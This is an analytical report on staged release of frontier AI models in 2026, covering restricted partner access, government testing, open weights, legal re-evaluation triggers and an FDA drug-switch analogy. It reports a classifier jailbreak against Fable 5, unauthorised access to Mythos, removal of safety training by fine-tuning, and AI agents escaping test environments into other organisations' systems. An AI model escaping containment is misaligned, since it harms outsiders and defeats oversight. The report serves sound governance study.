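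Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and the Amazon method had unblocked only requests within that margin. Every other model the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts a larger number of honest programmers. A US government testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards.

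The public stage therefore led to a repair in about three weeks. But if Anthropic is right about the other models, the repair prevented little harm. The tests before the release had also focused on universal jailbreaks, while the government acted on a narrow one. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer withdraws a model.

Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a framework for assessing jailbreaks. They propose to ask how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily other people could obtain it. Ease of access can change overnight if someone posts a little-known method online.

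The August step gave more people Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool in which a customer selects code and Mythos 5 returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack. This is probably much safer than letting customers converse with Mythos 5, but an attacker could also use the list of flaws if other people run the same code. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic enforces that condition.

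Mythos, the less guarded version, has so far stayed at the partner stage, available only to approved organisations. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 was not. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's page on the latest version, describes the same restriction.

### OpenAI and Google

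OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to about 20 partners that the US government had individually approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The models went on general release thirteen days later, on 9 July.

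Much of the safety testing came before the preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, as well as attacks by human experts. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest version, found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards worked and whether they interfered with legitimate use.

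*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that CAISI tested the models further during those thirteen days, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. This is more outside scrutiny than GPT-2 or Bing Chat received, but its effect is less clear. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it had altered the models.

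At the general release, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI would require users to have stronger account security, including hardware-backed passkeys, to keep access to its most cyber-focused models. That would make it harder for an intruder to take over an approved user's account. IT Brief UK also reported a total of about 700,000 hours of automated testing, roughly the same as before the preview, so the preview probably added little automated testing.

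The best-known check on OpenAI's next large model, GPT-6 Astra, was a pause rather than a preview. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company stopped work towards the release around the start of August because the model had triggered safety protocols, then released it about a month later with a warning about its hacking ability. The pause shows that OpenAI's checks could delay an important product, but it did not make the model harmless. When AISI switched off the safeguards, Astra broke into AISI's well-defended simulated network. The case for releasing it therefore depended on those safeguards working.

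In late September, OpenAI halted the release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after disappointing safety tests. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But he warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failures. A developer that fixes a fault between stages would need to show that the fix also works in situations the tests did not include.

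In the same collection of comments, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, argued that any small trial may miss problems because the behaviour of interacting AI agents can depend on how many there are. For example, 20 partners running a few hundred agents might see nothing wrong with a model whose agents behave badly when there are thousands of them.

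Google also restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Three leading developers have therefore used restricted releases within six months, though Google's announcement provides no evidence about widening access later.

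### What can the early stages achieve?

A small release limits how much harm a fault can do before somebody notices it. A few partners will trigger a rare fault far less often than the public would, and the developer can call 50 partners and ask them to stop using the model, which is impossible with millions of users. The developer gets this benefit even if it learns nothing from the partners, but only until the model goes public.

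Repairs would be a more lasting benefit, because they protect everyone who comes later, but so far the evidence that early stages lead to repairs is weak. Microsoft limited Bing Chat's conversations after the public had used it, although an earlier tester had reported the chatbot's hostility. Anthropic trained its additional classifier after releasing Fable 5, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the GPT-5.6 preview changed the models. Companies probably make many small repairs during early stages without announcing them, but the best-known repairs have followed wide releases.

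The best argument for the Mythos restriction is that it gave defenders a head start. Unlike an ordinary product trial, which protects the product's future users, Project Glasswing was meant to protect people who might never use Mythos but depend on software that others could attack with a similar model. For most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

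The value of a head start depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws. Suppose the partners find 10,000 flaws at once and developers can repair 100 a day. If attackers get a comparable model after 80 days, 2,000 flaws remain. Adding partners would help only if they brought people to write and test repairs. In practice, Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

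About 80 days after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. OpenAI released its model with safeguards, so attackers did not get the full benefit immediately. Still, a company that restricts its own model cannot control when other companies release comparable ones.

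### What does a clean record with vetted partners prove?

Releasing a model to partners first provides very little evidence about what attackers would do with it. Anthropic's partners had to meet security requirements before they got access, and they had reputations and contracts to lose. They were very unlikely to use the model to attack anyone, whether or not its safeguards were easy to break.

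Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are strong, there is a 99% chance that the partner stage passes without any misuse. If they are weak, the chance is still 98%, because the partners are honest. After a clean record, the probability that the safeguards are strong rises from 50% to only 50.3%:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98) ≈ 0.503

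Now suppose that skilled testers spend 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak. They have a 90% chance of finding nothing if the safeguards are strong, but only a 30% chance if they are weak. If they find nothing, the probability rises to 75%:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75

The best reply is that developers hire testers to imitate attackers and use partners, at least partly, to learn about things honest people can judge well. One example is whether the safeguards interrupt normal work, which was half of what OpenAI wanted to learn from its preview. Partners can also choose to act as attackers. Amazon, a founding member of Project Glasswing, employed the researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards.

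The reply is sound as long as the hired testers are as skilled and persistent as the attackers who come later. If 100 million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them spends an hour trying to break it, they will spend a thousand hours in total, which would be a lot of work for a test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 in total, and the company still expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It therefore also relied on monitoring, and required customers' data to be available for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

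### Do the restrictions hold?

Outsiders began using Mythos Preview the day Anthropic introduced it to its partners, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. They belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that they used this person's access and guessed the model's location from details about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

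The group was still using the model when Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group had got beyond the contractor's system, and the group had reportedly not used Mythos for attacks. But people outside the approved organisations had been able to reach the model from the first day, contrary to what the staged release assumed.

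The best reply to this objection is that a restriction can be worthwhile even if it occasionally fails, because a leak to a few people is much less dangerous than a public release. The group used the model through a system that somebody could shut off, and there is no sign that it obtained the weights.

The reply is more convincing for casual misuse than for determined attackers. A foreign intelligence service has more reason than a group of enthusiasts to look for a careless contractor, and it would not demonstrate its access to journalists. If such a service gets in while a small software company is still waiting for approval, the restriction has delayed a defender more than an attacker.

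Public release also exposes a model to distillation, in which someone collects its answers and trains another model on them to copy its abilities. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. The copy would not necessarily have the original's safeguards. Fable 5 passes suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, but a competitor can spread its questions over many accounts. The NCSC has also found that attackers use illegally resold access to commercial models, which suggests that a developer can know who opened an account without knowing who uses it.

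### Can a developer go back a stage?

A developer that hosts its own model can technically withdraw it within minutes, but this is harder in practice because customers have built products on it and competitors are ready to replace it. In June, only three days after the release, Anthropic was already using the number of users as an argument against narrowing access. It objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and said that the same standard would essentially stop all new releases in the industry.

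Pressure to widen access can also affect a trial before it starts. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it already planned to release the models generally "in the coming weeks". It said it was accepting the preview as the best route to wider availability and did not want government approval of this kind to become normal. OpenAI could still have delayed the release if the preview had gone badly. But staged deployment requires a decision each time access is widened, and a company that has already announced the wider release will find it harder to decide against it.

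Developers can sometimes stop or reverse a release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for almost three weeks and brought it back with a new safeguard, which shows that a developer can survive reversing even a very wide release, though Anthropic did so only because of a government order. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and halted GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition, but it made both decisions before releasing the models. These cases suggest that refusing to widen access is easier than narrowing it again, which is a reason to put the strictest check before the public stage.

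A company can also make a release less disruptive to reverse. If Anthropic had been able to remove access quickly for one group, American users and defenders might have kept access to both models in June. The order would still have affected many people, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but the company would have had an option besides removing access for everyone or for no one.

### Who decides who goes first?

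Access to a restricted model is valuable, so a developer gains power over other companies by choosing who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in computer security, where companies used to compete mainly through staff, data and infrastructure. Project Glasswing's founding members included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security vendors. A smaller competitor without access to Mythos might lose customers to them even if its staff were better.

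Government approval shifts some of this power to officials but doesn't remove it. For GPT-5.6, American officials individually approved the organisations that could use the model first. A foreign hospital or a company on bad terms with the administration might reasonably doubt that officials would judge it only on security grounds. OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders and international partners.

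Anthropic can reply that some organizations must get access first, and that starting with the makers of widely used software protects many people who have no access. If Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, every owner who installs the update benefits. Anthropic also offered its partners and other participants up to $100 million in free use, gave money to open-source security groups and later admitted more members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

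This reply justifies restricting access, but not letting the company that sells the model choose who gets it. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations it rejected. Security teams can apply for Anthropic's three levels of access, which is a step towards a more open procedure, but the company still makes the decisions.

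### Open weights: the stage without a way back

Publishing a model's weights largely solves the problem of who gets access first, because anyone with suitable computers can use them. It also lets a hospital run the model without sending patients' data to another company, researchers examine it independently, and speakers of a neglected language adapt it for themselves. Toh and Jain acknowledge these benefits in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) and mention that a US government agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

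They nevertheless oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models. A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and update the safeguards, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. If the developer discovers a serious fault the day after publication, it can release a better version, but attackers can keep the old one.

A safety test of the original model is also weak evidence of how safe modified copies are. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. Another group undid such training with only about 100 examples. Toh and Jain therefore want developers to test whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. They would allow open weights for models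 with limited abilities and have regulators or independent bodies decide which models qualify.

A developer can try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

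This approach has an advantage over refusal training, because making a model more willing to help does not give an attacker knowledge that the model never acquired. But the model kept most of the ability. It scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor's 33%, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because much of hacking consists of reading and writing code, which the company had good reason to teach the model well.

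The twelve days between the first release and the publication of the weights also left little time to learn from users. A longer wait would have had a limited effect, because users of a hosted model cannot fine-tune it as freely as people who have the weights. The developer would have to do that fine-tuning itself and test the result before publishing. After publication, other people can train the missing material back into Kimi K3.1 Pro or connect it to better hacking tools. These changes could raise its score above 81%, and Moonshot cannot lower the score of copies people already have.

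## When do laws and company policies require a new assessment?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 200, without changing the model. A *re-evaluation trigger* is a stated event or date that obliges a developer to assess risk again. An expansion like this one requires a new assessment by itself only if a rule includes wider access as a trigger. In most of the rules in force in 2026, the trigger is either a change to the model or a set date.

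### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks that arise from these models' abilities. The Act gives few details, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) adds more. Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi and other independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter for the European Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Meta said it would not sign, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

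The lighter of the Code's two levels of assessment consists of quick checks, such as automated tests, which a company runs at "appropriate trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in advance. The Code suggests defining these points by measures such as time, training compute and "user access". A company could commit to retesting a model each time it admits a larger group of users. But user access is only a suggestion, and a company can use training compute instead.

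A company must do a full assessment before it first puts a model on the EU market. Afterwards, it must redo any outdated parts if something has "materially undermined" its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include "access to additional tools" and a material change in how people use the model. The company must also update its Model Report, in which it justifies the release to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules).

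Under this rule, giving 150 more vetted organisations access for the same defensive work would probably not require a new assessment, but opening the model to the public almost certainly would. That distinction is sensible, though the company itself makes the first judgement about whether a release requires a new assessment.

Each Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification "would no longer hold". If a company wrote that its justification holds only while access is limited to approved organisations, a public release would oblige it to reassess. However, outsiders would rarely be able to check the list, because companies are only required to publish summaries of these reports and, according to CSET, only under limited conditions.

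The Code sets a stricter deadline for new tools than for new users. If a company deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. The Code treats copies of a model with different tools as different versions, so adding a tool counts as a change, but it is not clear that admitting more customers does. If it doesn't, the company may have only the general deadline of "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem, and by then the new customers may have been using the model for weeks.

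Companies must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, which partly covers this gap. But they can skip the update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed, and a model can gain a hundred million users without changing its capabilities or propensities (the ways it tends to behave). It is unclear whether more users would count as a new affordance, because an appendix lists the number of users under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" without specifying which items are affordances.

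Companies can also skip the update if they are about to release a more capable model, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. To use the second exemption, a company compares the two models' benchmark scores, known tendencies and safeguards, and checks that it foresees no materially different way for harm to happen. A model that qualifies doesn't need an outside evaluation either. Suppose a company has assessed a model that only businesses use and then releases a slightly weaker one to the public. The benchmark scores would support an exemption, even though the public may try things no business customer would. The company would find this risk only by checking for new kinds of harm, so if it checks carelessly, it could exempt a release that needs an assessment.

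The Code also leaves out harms that are serious but not systemic. For example, a chatbot that encourages lonely teenagers to depend on it may harm many of them without using any ability unique to the most advanced models.

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software. The provider must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification." *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a change counts as one if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Extending access to a new kind of user can therefore require a new assessment, while adding more users of the same kind does not. For example, a company that sells a scan-reading program for radiologists to twice as many hospitals needs no new assessment, but it probably needs one if it offers the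 program to patients at home, because the purpose has changed.

### Does EU law cover testing before release?

In 2026, AI agents under test at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The EU AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents.

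The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This arguably covers a company evaluating an unreleased model, even if the evaluation goes badly wrong. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent breaks into a real company's systems. The developers did not intend these agents to leave the test environment, and it is unclear whether an accident turns a closed test into a real-world one. The exclusion is also less useful to a company that was testing a model it already sold.

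The dispute is part of a wider uncertainty about whether the Act covers models that only their developers use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) considers this less clear, because the Act does not explicitly mention internal use. The Code covers "use of the model by the Signatory" and risks that arise during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law to a company that rejects it.

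The answer matters because a developer can widen an agent's access during a test, for instance by connecting it to the internet. If the exclusion applies, the Act cannot require a new assessment first. The exclusion is presumably meant to let developers experiment before their work affects anyone else, which is a weaker reason once a test has harmed outsiders. However, regulators have to apply the text, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found legal experts who question how far regulators' powers extend. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

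### California, New York and the US government

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on developers' own plans. Delaney and colleagues found in April 2026 that the two laws had substantially identical text. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they review safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. The first release to outsiders therefore calls for a review, but the wording does not settle whether later expanding access from partners to the public is a new decision to deploy. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but not when they give more people access to a model they haven't modified.

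Both laws also require reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". These reports cover a model's spread from one research team to the whole company, even if nobody treats the spread as a notable change. But a report may come late. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company gave it to partners, so the whole period of internal-only use could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

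According to Delaney and colleagues, neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to reassess before every expansion of access takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

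A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require licenses. As written, the framework covers new releases, not wider access to old ones, but officials tested GPT-5.6 between its preview for approved partners and its general release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name.

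Export controls address access more directly because they regulate who may receive a technology. The Commerce Department used them on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order set no rule for when a developer must reassess a model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot check whether the framework has a rule for later expansions of access.

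### What do the developers promise?

Until February 2026, two things triggered a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to such policies. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports cover all the company's public models, and internal ones if Anthropic determines they could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps these reports.

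A larger audience does not by itself require a new assessment under either the old triggers or the new schedule. The schedule still helps, because a report falls due even if the model has not changed. Anthropic also uses the reports to assess its security controls and safeguards, which matter more as access widens. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, the power to request external reviews of the reports in April.

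The disadvantage of periodic reports is that access can widen before the next one is due. Anthropic offered the public a model similar in capability to Mythos Preview nine weeks after offering Mythos Preview to 50 organisations, which is less than the shortest interval between reports. The public model, Fable 5, came with a system card because Anthropic publishes one with each new model, but the 150 organisations that joined in early June got an existing model.

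OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, has a more direct trigger. It takes effect when OpenAI significantly changes the conditions under which it deploys an existing model, such as by enabling fine-tuning or publishing the weights, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. OpenAI decides whether a larger audience is a significant enough change. Zhu also points to a footnote that ordinarily exempts models from additional safety measures if OpenAI made them by fine-tuning or shrinking a model that falls below its "High" danger level. This exemption may matter for access because companies often give free users a smaller, cheaper model.

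Google DeepMind leaves more to its own discretion. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Under version 3.0 of DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", where an earlier version had "will" instead of "may". This wording allows DeepMind to reassess a model when its audience grows but does not require it to. The next version, from April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count.

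The rules give different answers when a developer widens access to an unchanged model that only vetted partners have used:

| Rule | 150 more vetted organisations | The general public |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably no new assessment | New assessment almost certainly required |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Depends on the developer's framework | Required if this is a new decision to deploy |
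| US federal framework | No known requirement | Voluntary government testing |
| Anthropic's policy | At the next scheduled report | At the next scheduled report |
| OpenAI's policy | Probably no new assessment | Required if earlier reports no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind's policy | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |

### Can outsiders tell when a trigger disappears?

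A published trigger is of limited use if the company can drop it unnoticed. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety policies and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the company had published an account of its changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each material change.

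The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 (30%) completely. For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the general subject but not what happened to the particular commitment. On Zhu's strict measure, which combines the two groups, the accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes.

Anthropic's dropped trigger belongs to the second group. Its announcement gave the new schedule of reports every three to six months but did not mention that the fourfold-compute trigger was gone. Its account of this revision was by far the longest of the eight, at more than 14,000 words, but properly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. The South Korean internet company Naver was more open about a similar change in July 2026. It had promised to assess a system early if the system's performance increased sixfold, and it said in a press release that it was replacing this criterion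 with separate ones for context, use case and impact. The new criteria may also suit wider access better, since they take account of how people use a system.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the policy. On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Counting only complete omissions nearly closes the gap, to 33% against 30%. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide the changes, and suggests instead that the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what is new.

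The figures depend on difficult judgements. A language model did the first round of coding, other runs and models checked it, and Zhu was the only human judge. The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had properly announced them. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other models' coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's, so the broad finding seems fairly robust.

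Developers can satisfy existing rules on framework changes with a general explanation. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification, and the Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would show every change, though not always its effect on the commitment. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the one that removed the trigger.

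### Who looks for new risks after a release?

Many triggers work only if somebody notices that the earlier assessment has failed. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine companies scored 10% or less for having a process to discover new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere did best, at 50%. Meta described regular workshops on possible threats but did not commit to a schedule.

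Ten companies scored 10% or less for having a process for adding newly discovered risks to later assessments. Meta again scored highest, at 75%, but its process began only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it would miss a model that makes one difficult step much easier for a human attacker. Ten companies also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing abilities. A company that doesn't monitor these changes may keep relying on an assessment that assumed less capable attackers.

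These grades apply to documents, and companies may do more than their documents promise. OpenAI, for example, compares its forecasts with what its models do in real conversations. But if a company's policy doesn't require a practice, the company can stop it without breaking any promise.

Even the best grades for specifying how often a company would evaluate its models are a poor guide to current policy. Anthropic scored 100% for combining a time interval with a compute trigger, and Naver scored 90% for promising quarterly assessments, or earlier ones after a sixfold improvement, but both had replaced those commitments by July 2026. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

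### Should one new tool count?

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy California law, New York law and the EU Code. A developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether its safety case still holds. The answer depends on the model's means (its abilities), motive (its inclination to cause harm) and opportunity (its chance to do so undetected, given its permissions and the monitoring). If any of these has increased the risk, the developer submits an updated report within 14 days. Minor changes to an already assessed system, "such as adding a single new tool", do not by themselves bring it within the standard's scope.

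Their reason is that reporting should be proportional to risk, and internal models change constantly through short-lived variants and experiments. Suppose 20 teams each connect one tool a week. Over a 13-week quarter, the developer would have to report 260 changes, most of them trivial, and a regulator could easily overlook the few that mattered. Delaney and colleagues accept that small changes can add up to a large one, so they would also require a report every three months.

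But a single tool can make a large difference. Connecting an agent to a queue of customers' tickets gave strangers a route to a company's database, and turning on Gemini gave public map keys access to private files. A calculator and a program that can alter training code each count as one tool, but only the second gives a model a new opportunity for sabotage. Answering the proposal's question about opportunity would reveal this risk, but the question about scope comes first. A developer that had already dismissed the tool as minor might never reach the opportunity question, and its next quarterly report could be almost three months away.

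Those cases involved products that strangers could reach. Most users of an internal system are employees, so a new internal tool is probably less dangerous on average. But an internal agent that reads web pages is exposed to strangers' instructions too, and it may have access to the company's most sensitive systems.

The exclusion would be safer if it depended on what the tool connects to. A developer could exempt any tool that gives the model no new data, permissions or source of outside text, and recheck the safety case before adding any other tool. Most of the 260 changes would still need no report. This would also fit the EU Code better, because the Code lists additional tools as a possible reason for a new assessment if they materially change what a model can do.

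## What should be checked before access widens?

Even rules that require a new assessment give little guidance on what to check when only the audience has changed. Other industries have more experience with this. Drug regulators decide whether people can safely buy a medicine without seeing a doctor. Chemical plant operators review modifications before making them, and some safety engineers keep a list of the assumptions behind their analysis.

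### Selling a prescription drug over the counter

When a prescription drug becomes available over the counter, the tablet stays the same, but a doctor no longer decides who should take it. The manufacturer therefore has to show that consumers can use the drug safely and effectively with only the label to guide them. The FDA (2023), the US drug regulator, described the studies usually used to show this in a briefing on the contraceptive pill Opill.

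In a label-comprehension study, typically 300 to 600 people read the label and answer questions about imaginary customers, consulting the label if they need to. In a self-selection study, people decide whether the drug is suitable for themselves, and a health professional often checks their decision against their medical history. In an actual-use study, people take the drug home and use it with as little help as they would have after buying it in a shop.

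For the most important questions, the FDA usually sets a target of 90% correct answers. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to reach this figure, so a small study can miss the target even if 92% of its answers are correct. The FDA also asks for about a third of participants to have limited literacy, because about a third of the population does.

Merck wanted to sell a low dose of its cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription to people at moderate risk of heart disease, but many people misjudged whether it was suitable for them. Buyers had to be above a certain age, have cholesterol within a certain range and have one additional risk factor. People at higher risk needed a doctor's supervision, and people at lower risk did not need the drug. In a study of more than 1,400 people, only about 72% judged their suitability correctly, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects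 OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. Of the 662 who saw one version of the label, 439 correctly ruled themselves out, 34 correctly chose the drug and 189 were wrong. Pharmacy Times' *OTC Mevacor Gets Thumbs Down Again* (2008) adds that 25% of those who wanted the drug had too little risk of heart disease to qualify.

The FDA's advisers voted 10–2 against open sale of lovastatin in December 2007, although they generally agreed that it was safe and effective. They had also voted against it in 2005, after a trial in which many people had chosen correctly only with a doctor's advice. The wider release would remove that safeguard. MDedge's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* reports that most advisers did not expect customers to consult doctors as often once the drug was on the shelves.

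Opill's results were not clearly better, but the FDA approved it in July 2023:

| | Lovastatin (2007) | Opill (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main self-selection study | More than 1,400 | 1,772 |
| What users had to know | Their cholesterol level and other risk factors | Mainly whether they had certain illnesses or symptoms |
| Correct decisions | About 72% of all participants | 65% of the 102 people who should not have used it |
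| Advisers' vote | 10–2 against, with one abstention | Unanimously in favour |

In the first Opill study, 477 people answered questions about 14 important messages on the label, and the results missed the 90% target for seven of them. In the self-selection study, Sober, Bradford and colleagues judged the pill unsuitable for 102 of the 1,772 participants (*Evaluation of consumer self-selection of a proposed over-the-counter, progestin-only daily oral contraceptive*). Of these 102 people, 66 decided correctly and 36 did not. Those 36 were about a third of the people who should have refused the pill, but only 2% of all participants.

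The FDA was most concerned about people with breast cancer, because the hormone in Opill may make some tumours grow. A separate study therefore recruited 206 people with current or past breast cancer, and 95% of them correctly judged that they should not take Opill. The confidence interval ran from 91% to 97%, so the result met the target.

In the actual-use study, about 30% of the 883 people who took the pill home reported taking more tablets than they had received. In *Decisional Memorandum*, which explains the FDA's decision, Murry (2023) suspects that the electronic diary was badly designed, that its reminders confused people, or that payments encouraged them to report too much. The study therefore could not reliably show whether people would take the pill every day.

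Murry approved Opill anyway because the alternative was less effective contraception or none. Users of condoms and spermicides, the contraceptives already sold without a prescription, have about 14 to 28 pregnancies per 100 people a year, compared with perhaps seven for Opill users. About a third of the participants had been using no contraception.

An AI developer could follow these studies by recruiting people like the intended new users, giving them only the help they will have after release, and checking whether they recognise tasks for which the product is unsuitable. It should report results separately for people who ought to decline to use the product, since the average can hide their results. It should also test its measuring tools first, as Murry says the FDA will now expect manufacturers to do.

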